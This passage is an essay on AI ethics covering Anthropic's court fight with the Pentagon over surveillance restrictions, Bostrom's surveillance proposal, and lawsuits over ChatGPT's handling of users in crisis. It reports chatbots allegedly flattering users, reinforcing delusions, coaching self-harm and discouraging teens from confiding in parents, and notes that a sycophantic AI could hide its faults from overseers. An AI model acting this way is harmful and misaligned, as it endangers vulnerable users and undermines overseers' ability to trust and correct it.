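American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for work such as analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

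Anthropic argued that surveillance law is out of date. Its head, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without the warrant they would need to demand similar records from a phone company. This matters much more once AI can combine the records into a profile of everyone in the country. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

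In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. But according to Common Dreams, he also said in the statement that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values".

The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who should decide. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called his concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a company that can forbid surveillance might also forbid something that voters want. But a company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose doesn't stop the government from buying another company's, and the court noted that the Pentagon was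 free to do so.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth went well beyond changing suppliers by barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. He also declared it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

He made this designation under two laws, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions about it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her order says that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. It also says that a senior official wrote "we are very close here" about a contract the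 day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk.

A week after the ruling, the same official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably, because an overly constrained AI might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

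According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

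Both rulings are about how the government may treat a company that refuses to help it use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI this way. The Pentagon cited national security, as the Justice Department did in the Southaven case, rather than the distant future.

### Bostrom's freedom tags

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom weighs near-total surveillance against the survival of civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. We were lucky that physics does not allow this.

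His case for surveillance runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, we may at some point draw a black ball that lets individuals cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it, even at the cost of their own lives.
3. We cannot un-invent it, and secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment would not reliably stop everyone.
4. Civilisation would then survive only if states could watch people closely enough to stop an attack before it happened.

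Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterrable. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent, 80 cities would still be lost. The police would have to stop 99.99 per cent to bring the expected number below one.

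Making people less violent would help surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know how destructive a black ball would be, and a single person could cause catastrophe with the worst ones.

Bostrom therefore imagines a "freedom tag", which everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions and send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the AI passes the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Citizens may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom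 supposes the cost might fall to about $140 per person a year, or just over a trillion dollars worldwide.

Even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that in a year it flags all 8,000 plotters, but also one innocent person in every thousand. It would then flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter. In Bostrom's scheme, a flag leads to a closer look, not straight to prison. This is an important protection, but people also looked at the evidence against Williams and Lipps before arresting them. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

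He has serious reservations about all this. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He mentions these dangers only briefly because they are well known, and says the paper does not assess whether they outweigh the benefits.

The most troubling part of Bostrom's argument is about timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a black ball might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody could later turn the key. He suggests making it work only with the permission of several independent bodies. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Those are reasonable hopes, but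 a government that wanted to misuse the system could start by replacing the people who run the independent bodies.

Bostrom's case for surveillance doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers he is known for. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be 1.2 billion people. Someone who holds a person-affecting view also has plenty of reason to fear such an event.

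The argument also supports much less surveillance than a government might use it to defend. Bostrom says it favours the capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and other powers only so far as they help to create that capacity. Matching the face of a suspected fraudster or an immigrant doesn't stop anyone from destroying a city. A government could argue that its face database might one day help against a technology capable of destroying civilisation, but that argument would defend almost any database.

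### Repression that nobody can end

The long-run argument against surveillance is that it could produce lock-in. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of AI enabling a robust totalitarian regime to last for an extremely long time. Such a regime would harm people in every later generation, so longtermists have as much reason to fear it as civil libertarians do.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how present surveillance could lead to an existential catastrophe. Governments adopt tools that recognise faces and voices, predict crimes or claim to read emotions from tiny facial movements. The state learns more about its citizens and gains more power over them. Law and oversight fail to keep up, even in democracies with a strong rule of law. This makes it more likely that a repressive government will emerge and become stable. If that happened across the whole world, it would be an existential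 catastrophe.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose this link as part of a conceptual model and do not measure it. It is a single line in a diagram that connects today's AI with several existential risks, and the diagram contains no probabilities. They say that surveillance makes such a regime possible, however likely it is, and they call attempts to compare the sizes of the risks from the diagram "speculative at best". They tentatively consider surveillance less worrying than AI's effect on rivalry between states, because rivalry contributes to five of the six risks they identify and surveillance to only one.

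The model includes little detail on how total surveillance would make a government impossible to remove. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germans in 1989, but the regime fell anyway, partly because the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowds.

AI could make a similar refusal less likely next time. A government that depends on 90,000 officers has to keep most of them loyal, but software could let it manage with far fewer people. Anthropic's restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are therefore closely connected, because a government could use surveillance to find its opponents and autonomous weapons to shoot them, without relying on soldiers who might refuse. A supplier's ability to refuse matters more when fewer officers and soldiers are in a position to do so. Even so, one supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard if the government can turn to another, as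 Hegseth said he could.

Dictatorships also fall because they lose wars or because their subjects can see that people live better abroad. Surveillance at home doesn't prevent either, so a permanent dictatorship would probably need to have no serious foreign rivals. This makes Bostrom's proposal more dangerous, because he thinks fully protecting civilisation also requires a global authority strong enough to compel states. Freedom tags would not be enough if some countries refused to use them. He acknowledges that if the wrong people captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress".

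Black balls and lock-in could both ruin the future, and which we should fear more depends largely on whether we could recover. A black ball that killed 15 per cent of humanity would probably be the worst event in history, but the survivors could rebuild, as Europe did after losing a larger share of its people to the Black Death. Nobody could recover from a permanent tyranny. Someone who cares only about the distant future should therefore tolerate a good deal of danger from black balls to avoid a small chance of lock-in, unless the black ball could kill everyone. Someone who cares more about people alive today might well accept a small chance of lock-in to avoid that danger.

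### Is it wrong to watch people who never find out?

On one view, surveillance can violate people's rights even if it has no bad consequences. Suppose your neighbour watches you at home through a telescope for years, but tells nobody and does nothing with what he learns. You never find out, and it doesn't affect your life. Most people would still say that he wronged you, because it was up to you who saw you at home. On this view, a freedom tag would wrong everyone in the same way, and blurring the picture would reduce the wrong but not remove it. Reuters reports that Anthropic similarly opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

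The strongest reply is that other people have rights too. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious person could kill billions. A country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would expose foreigners to that danger and so threaten their right not to be killed. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven. He adds that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were "truly necessary" to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

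He is probably right about most people. We already let strangers search our bags at airports, and few of us feel wronged. Some people who believe in side constraints would refuse the tag whatever the danger, but many allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe.

However, the reply depends on the surveillance being necessary, and somebody would have to show that for a particular threat. An airport search takes a few minutes, applies only to people about to fly, and addresses a known danger. A freedom tag would watch everyone all the time to guard against a weapon that may never exist.

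Bostrom also suggests measures that would intrude on far fewer people. Governments could monitor staff at certain biology laboratories and check their backgrounds. They could also restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely supervised companies, so that nobody could buy a machine to do it at home. These measures would give only partial protection, since they wouldn't stop a black ball from another field. But the scientists being monitored would have chosen dangerous work and could leave it. A government that hasn't tried such measures can't credibly say that it needs to put a camera on everybody.

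## What do companies owe the users their AI harms?

Chatbot users choose to open the app, whereas the residents of Southaven did not choose to live beside gas turbines and Angela Lipps did not choose to have her face in a police search. AI companies can therefore argue that users who were harmed had accepted the risk, a defence that xAI cannot offer its neighbours. The strength of that defence depends on what the risk was, what the company told users about it, and what state they were in at the time.

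### Delusion, suicide, medicine and dependence

A chatbot can encourage a delusion by agreeing with it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. Flattery about a user's poem does little damage, but someone in a manic episode who thinks he has made a world-changing discovery may get hours of agreement in the middle of the night, whereas a friend would have told him to see a doctor. A Californian man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

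A chatbot can fail a suicidal user by answering a dangerous question, or by keeping the conversation going when the user needs another person. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tested for the first failure in a study that Fortune (2025) covered. Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by risk, and the researchers put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, but they did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. The researchers sent only single questions, so the study provides little evidence about how a chatbot would respond to a teenager who has confided in it for months.

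In the same summer, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT replies to be harmful. They chose their prompts to find failures, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

Medical advice can also go wrong when the model is able to give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual methods. Newer models have more medical knowledge than the ones in this trial, but much of the trouble came from users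 leaving out important details or not picking the right suggestion from several.

The lawsuits describe worse cases. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's bad advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

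It is harder to tell how much chatbots contribute to emotional dependence. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic of conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

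### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show possible signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column assumes the percentages had not changed.

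| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. OpenAI also warns that its detection system raises false alarms. These can outnumber correct alarms when the system is looking for something rare, as with Bostrom's freedom tags. The system will also miss some people in crisis, including those who never mention how they feel.

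Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused these crises, or that it is harmless. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. To find out whether ChatGPT makes matters worse, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or randomly assign people to different versions.

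At this scale, even a small failure rate can harm many people. If 1.35 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, and one in a thousand of them gets a reply that makes things worse, that is 1,350 people a week.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son towards his death. They say OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use that technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

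In October 2025 the parents added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam died, TIME (2025) reported. Their lawyers now accuse the company of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. This could increase the damages, but the family will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its lawyers told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, as Claims Journal (2025) reports. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

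The 100 referrals support both sides. ChatGPT repeatedly pointed Adam towards help, which suggests that a safeguard was working. But the referrals also suggest that his messages set it off more than 100 times and the conversations still went on. A jury would need to know what else ChatGPT wrote to him.

Many other families and users have sued since then. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In August, another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Neither ruling decides whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

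### Florida and eight other states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. It brought ten consumer protection claims and is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked that court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports.

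On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite its flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

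OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with tighter guardrails and parental controls. The eight cases are new, and their allegations are unproven.

These states are suing over what OpenAI told the public, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Their allegation also matters for consent, because people cannot accept a risk that a company has hidden from them.

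### Benefits to everyone else

OpenAI's most straightforward defence is that ChatGPT helps far more people than it harms. OpenAI says people use it to learn new skills and find their way through complex healthcare systems, and believes it can give them a supportive space to work through their feelings. That may be a large benefit for someone awake at 3 a.m. with nobody to call. ChatGPT may well have prevented some suicides, though nobody has a reliable count of these either.

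The company told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. But an average can hide the people at greatest risk. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

The benefits of chatbots are a good reason to offer them, but a weaker reason to leave out a particular safeguard, because most users would get the same help with their homework if the safeguard were there. Some safeguards do have drawbacks. A chatbot that ends every conversation about sadness with a hotline number may drive away someone who would have kept talking and later agreed to see a doctor. Companies have to weigh that risk against the danger of letting the conversation continue, but both affect people alive today, so the distant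 future isn't relevant to the decision.

The benefits a company provides to one user don't determine what it owes another. A hospital that saves thousands of lives a year still has to compensate a patient injured by a careless surgeon.

### Whose fault is misuse?

In the Raine case, OpenAI's lawyers also relied on personal responsibility, attributing the harm to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). OpenAI's terms require teenagers to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards or use it for self-harm. The company's help page warns users to check what ChatGPT tells them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

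Personal responsibility is a reasonable defence in some cases. An adult who reads a clear warning that a chatbot makes mistakes in tax law and still files its answer unchecked should bear at least part of the loss. But this defence is weak for the harms in these lawsuits. People with psychosis can't easily check their beliefs against reality, and a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm will not stop someone who no longer wants to live.

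Carmakers know that some people drive badly, and we still expect them to fit seat belts. American product liability law likewise generally expects manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI's estimates make it very hard for the company to claim now that it can't foresee suicidal conversations. But the estimates came out six months after Adam died, so they don't prove what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT.

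OpenAI also argues that Section 230 blocks the family's claims. This American law protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. A forum's owner can point to the user who wrote a dangerous message, but nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies, so applying the law to them would stretch it considerably.

### Learning from release

The defence that connects injured users to the long-run future is that companies make advanced AI safer by releasing weaker systems first. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for a gradual transition to AGI and for a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The reasoning is roughly this:

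1. Very capable AI could do enormous damage if its developers did not understand its faults.
2. They cannot predict in a laboratory everything that people will do with a system.
3. Releasing weaker systems exposes faults while mistakes are still small enough to survive.
4. What developers learn from those faults helps them to make stronger systems safe.

OpenAI wrote in the same document that it wants AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe", but it did not say that this hope excuses injuries to users. In the lawsuits it denies causing the deaths, and its statement on the litigation promises to keep improving its technology "in line with our mission". So OpenAI does not argue here either that a few deaths now matter little compared with humanity safely reaching the stars.

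In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. Sycophancy may matter far more in advanced AI, since a system that tells its overseers what they want to hear could hide its own faults from them. Developers who learn to reduce sycophancy in chatbots may be gaining knowledge that everyone will need when AI is more advanced.

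However, OpenAI could have discovered that problem before the public did. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the model anyway because the other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to approve a release were specifically for sycophancy.

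The improvements that OpenAI announced that October raise a similar doubt. In an automated test on more than 1,000 conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27 per cent of the time, and the new version 92 per cent. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the August version did much better than 27 per cent in normal use. But the company made this improvement within about two months, with the help of more than 170 clinicians, whom it could have consulted before the August release. OpenAI only then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

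In OpenAI's favour, its researchers used real conversations to work out which problems to test for, and they could not have predicted all of those problems. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that brief laboratory tests would tend to miss. By February 2026, it was simulating extended conversations about mental health. Once researchers have seen a failure in real use, they can often reproduce it without putting anyone else at risk.

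OpenAI could also have learned from real use while putting fewer people in danger. Medical researchers usually try a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, and stop if too many come to harm. OpenAI increases its models' capabilities gradually, but a new default model may reach hundreds of millions of people within days, including teenagers. The company could release a model to adults first, limit very long sessions, or send conversations that show acute distress to a more careful model, as it began to do in September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Its researchers would still see how the model failed. The main drawback would be a delay of a few months, which hardly matters on the timescale of a cosmic future.

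A defender could reply that even a slightly better lesson about safety might be worth a great deal if it lowers the risk of extinction. But harming users can also set back the strategy of gradual release. Florida is asking a court to restrict OpenAI's next models, citing injuries to young people. Anyone who thinks OpenAI's gradual releases are humanity's best route to safe AI should see this as a reason to have protected those young people better.

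### Customers or test subjects?

A carmaker that studies crashes to design better brakes is not experimenting on drivers, because it sold them the cars for transport and would rather there had been no crashes. Most people who use ChatGPT are customers in the same sense. But the gradual-release defence justifies exposing them to risk partly by what OpenAI learns from them, which makes them more like subjects in a trial. Researchers who run trials have to explain the risks, get approval from an independent committee, watch for injuries and let people withdraw. A company that justifies risks to its users by what it learns from them should accept similar duties.

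Accepting the terms of use is poor evidence of consent to a trial. Few people read the terms, and a general warning about mistakes doesn't tell them that a chatbot might reinforce a delusion. A 13-year-old can't give informed consent alone, and a parent who lets a child use a chatbot for homework has not agreed to months of private conversations about suicide. Someone may also be well when they sign up and become ill later. OpenAI plans to let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. This is a good response to the problem of later illness because people can make the decision while they are well.

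Some of the people at risk never signed up. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a plaintiff using the name Doe alleges that ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. Doe wants punitive damages and a court order requiring safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs. When the man opened his account, he could not agree to anything on behalf of the person he was stalking.

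### Who pays the injured?

An injured user or a bereaved family usually has to sue and show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm. This is particularly difficult after a suicide, which rarely has a single cause. The case may take years, and the company's lawyers may use the dead person's private messages against the family. The states' lawsuits could lead to large penalties and better safeguards, but the money might not go to the people who were hurt.

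AI companies could set up a fund like the one the United States has for vaccine injuries. A vaccine may protect millions of people and seriously injure a few, so the government puts a small tax on each dose and uses the money to pay people with recognised injuries, who don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Ten cents a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would raise $90 million, enough for 90 payments of a million dollars. The fund would sometimes pay for harms that a chatbot did not cause, and the companies would still need the threat of lawsuits to discourage carelessness. But if OpenAI is right that everyone gains from what it learns by releasing its models, it is hard to see why the Raines should bear so much of the harm.

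## May some people be harmed for the sake of far greater value later?

A compensation fund could support a bereaved family, but it could not help the person who died. A benefit to somebody else, however large, cannot help that person either. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and it is one of the main grounds for thinking that a wonderful future would not entitle us to harm people now.

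### One person's loss and another's gain

People sensibly sit through an hour of painful dental work to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person has the pain and gets the relief. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and that utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He saw the same fault in how it treats generations, because a utilitarian could ask a poor generation for heavy sacrifices so that later generations, who would be much richer anyway, could have still more.

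Robert Nozick made the point more bluntly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that society consists of individual people, with no single being that gives something up now and enjoys more later. Whoever sacrifices one person for the others uses that person and gives them nothing in return. Nozick inferred that morality includes side constraints, which differ from goals. Suppose rioters will kill five people unless a sheriff frames an innocent man, whom the courts will then hang. A sheriff whose goal is to minimize violations of rights should frame the man, but if rights are side constraints, he must not, even though five people will die. By the same reasoning, if there is a side constraint against poisoning people, a company can't justify poisoning its neighbours by predicting that its AI will one day prevent other poisonings.

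But the separateness of persons doesn't establish side constraints by itself. An ambulance driver who goes to a crash with five casualties instead of one with a single casualty doesn't compensate the person left behind, yet few people would think the driver did wrong. A utilitarian can reply that she recognizes that people are separate and counts each of them once.

The driver fails to save someone, whereas the sheriff gets someone killed. Constraints therefore also depend on the idea that there are stronger reasons against doing harm than against allowing it. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two cases. It seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but acceptable to let one person drown to save three.

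Nozick avoided saying whether constraints still hold when breaking them would avert a "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers who believe in constraints think they give way when enough is at stake, a position called moderate deontology. The essay on the forum, for instance, accepts that it is permissible to kill one person to save billions. Anyone who thinks the whole future is at stake will naturally ask whether we have reached that point.

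### Do constraints give way when the stakes are high?

Strong longtermism makes one claim about which options are best and another about what we ought to do. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill connected the two with a principle about stakes. When the stakes are very high, they wrote, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", so that we ought simply to do whatever is best. (A prerogative is our freedom to give extra weight to our own lives and projects.)

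Two good examples suggest that what is right can depend on how much is at stake. Kant held that you should not lie to a would-be murderer even when a friend's life depends on it, and few people agree with him. In Britain during the Second World War, people seem to have had a duty to live frugally, leave their families and risk their lives, which people aren't usually obliged to do.

Taken literally, though, the 2019 principle is alarming. If 10²⁴ future lives could be affected, the stakes are always very high, and hardly any constraint would rule out a project that promised to help them. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argued that we should reject the principle.

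The 2021 version is much narrower. Greaves and MacAskill now say that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and "there are no serious side-constraints". They think that donating to protect the far future, or choosing a career that does so, meets all three conditions. They also allow that some acts, possibly including torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes.

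This version of the principle covers declining to help people, but not harming them. A donor who funds AI safety instead of bed nets lets some people die of malaria whom she could have saved. This is grave, but it breaks no constraint. A company whose smog harms its neighbours does break one, if there is any constraint against doing harm, so the 2021 principle doesn't support the company. Defending the Southaven turbines this way would require the earlier version of the principle, which Greaves and MacAskill replaced.

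*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the new principle extremely modest because moderate deontologists already accept that enough value can override even the most serious constraints. That is correct, but it also gives a defender of the turbines the premise they need. If saving billions of people can justify a killing, perhaps a small chance of a trillion future lives can justify the turbines' smog.

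### A million lives, or a small chance of many more

Suppose a moderate deontologist would allow the killing of one innocent person only if it saved at least a million others. Now compare a killing that is certain to save a million people with one that has a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶. The expected number of lives saved is the same, since 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁶. So if "stakes" means expected value, the second killing is as permissible as the first, even though the killer can be almost certain that it will save no one.

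The examples that make exceptions for high stakes attractive are different. Kant's murderer is standing at the door, and in 1940 a German invasion of Britain was a real prospect. Greaves and MacAskill seem to recognise the difference. In the footnote where they reject the guillotine, they write that something close to absolutism is much more plausible for such serious constraints, or at least that "it takes more than mere ex ante goodness" to justify breaking them. *Ex ante* goodness is how good a gamble looks before we know the outcome, which on their approach means its expected value. So two leading defenders of strong longtermism deny that a huge expected value alone can justify an atrocity.

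Some tiny probabilities matter because they add up. If a thousand firms each add one in a million to the chance of something marvellous, together they add about one in a thousand. It therefore makes sense to judge the firms together. But a firm that appeals to their combined contribution must also count the harm they all do, and ask whether they could have achieved the same thing with less of it.

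In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that naive calculations that justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice. He also wrote that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when the harm would lead to the best outcome. Better forecasting would weaken only the first of these points.

Within months, MacAskill publicly pointed to his book's warnings after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to longtermist causes, and MacAskill had advised his foundation. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year. Nobody can say how far ideas about the future influenced him, but FTX's customers had not agreed to fund longtermist causes.

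### A hundred million tiny claims

The philosopher Emma Curran doubts that a vast future even justifies declining to help people now. Her paper *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) starts with a driverless train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make the passengers late. The bystander should stop it however many passengers there are. A million small delays don't add up to a complaint as serious as the man's, partly because no one person suffers all of them.

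She then imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for either a medical treatment or research into AI security. The treatment would almost certainly save ten patients who will certainly die without it. Each of the 100 million people in a country faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk.

| | Treating the patients | AI security research |
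|---|---|---|
| People helped | 10 | 100 million |
| Fall in each person's risk of death | almost 100 percentage points | 0.00005 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved | almost 10 | 50 |

Arthur should fund the research if he goes by expected value. But if he compares people one at a time, each patient's claim on him is about two million times as strong as any citizen's.

Some philosophers allow weaker claims to add up against a stronger one as long as they are not too much weaker. They would save ten people from paralysis in all four limbs rather than one person from death. Curran argues that the citizens' claims are too weak to add up even on this view. She imagines a man who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. He ought to cross, despite a tiny risk that a car will kill him. She reasons that if he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life,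 then a citizen's tiny risk can't be weighed against a patient's near-certain death.

In Curran's example, an AI catastrophe kills either everyone in the country or nobody. There is no outcome in which 50 people die, and Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save no one. Curran argues that treating the patients would lead to the deaths of 50 people, with claims as strong as anyone's, only if the risks were independent. If each citizen separately risked catching a disease, about 50 more of them would die without the research, and Arthur could tell the patients so.

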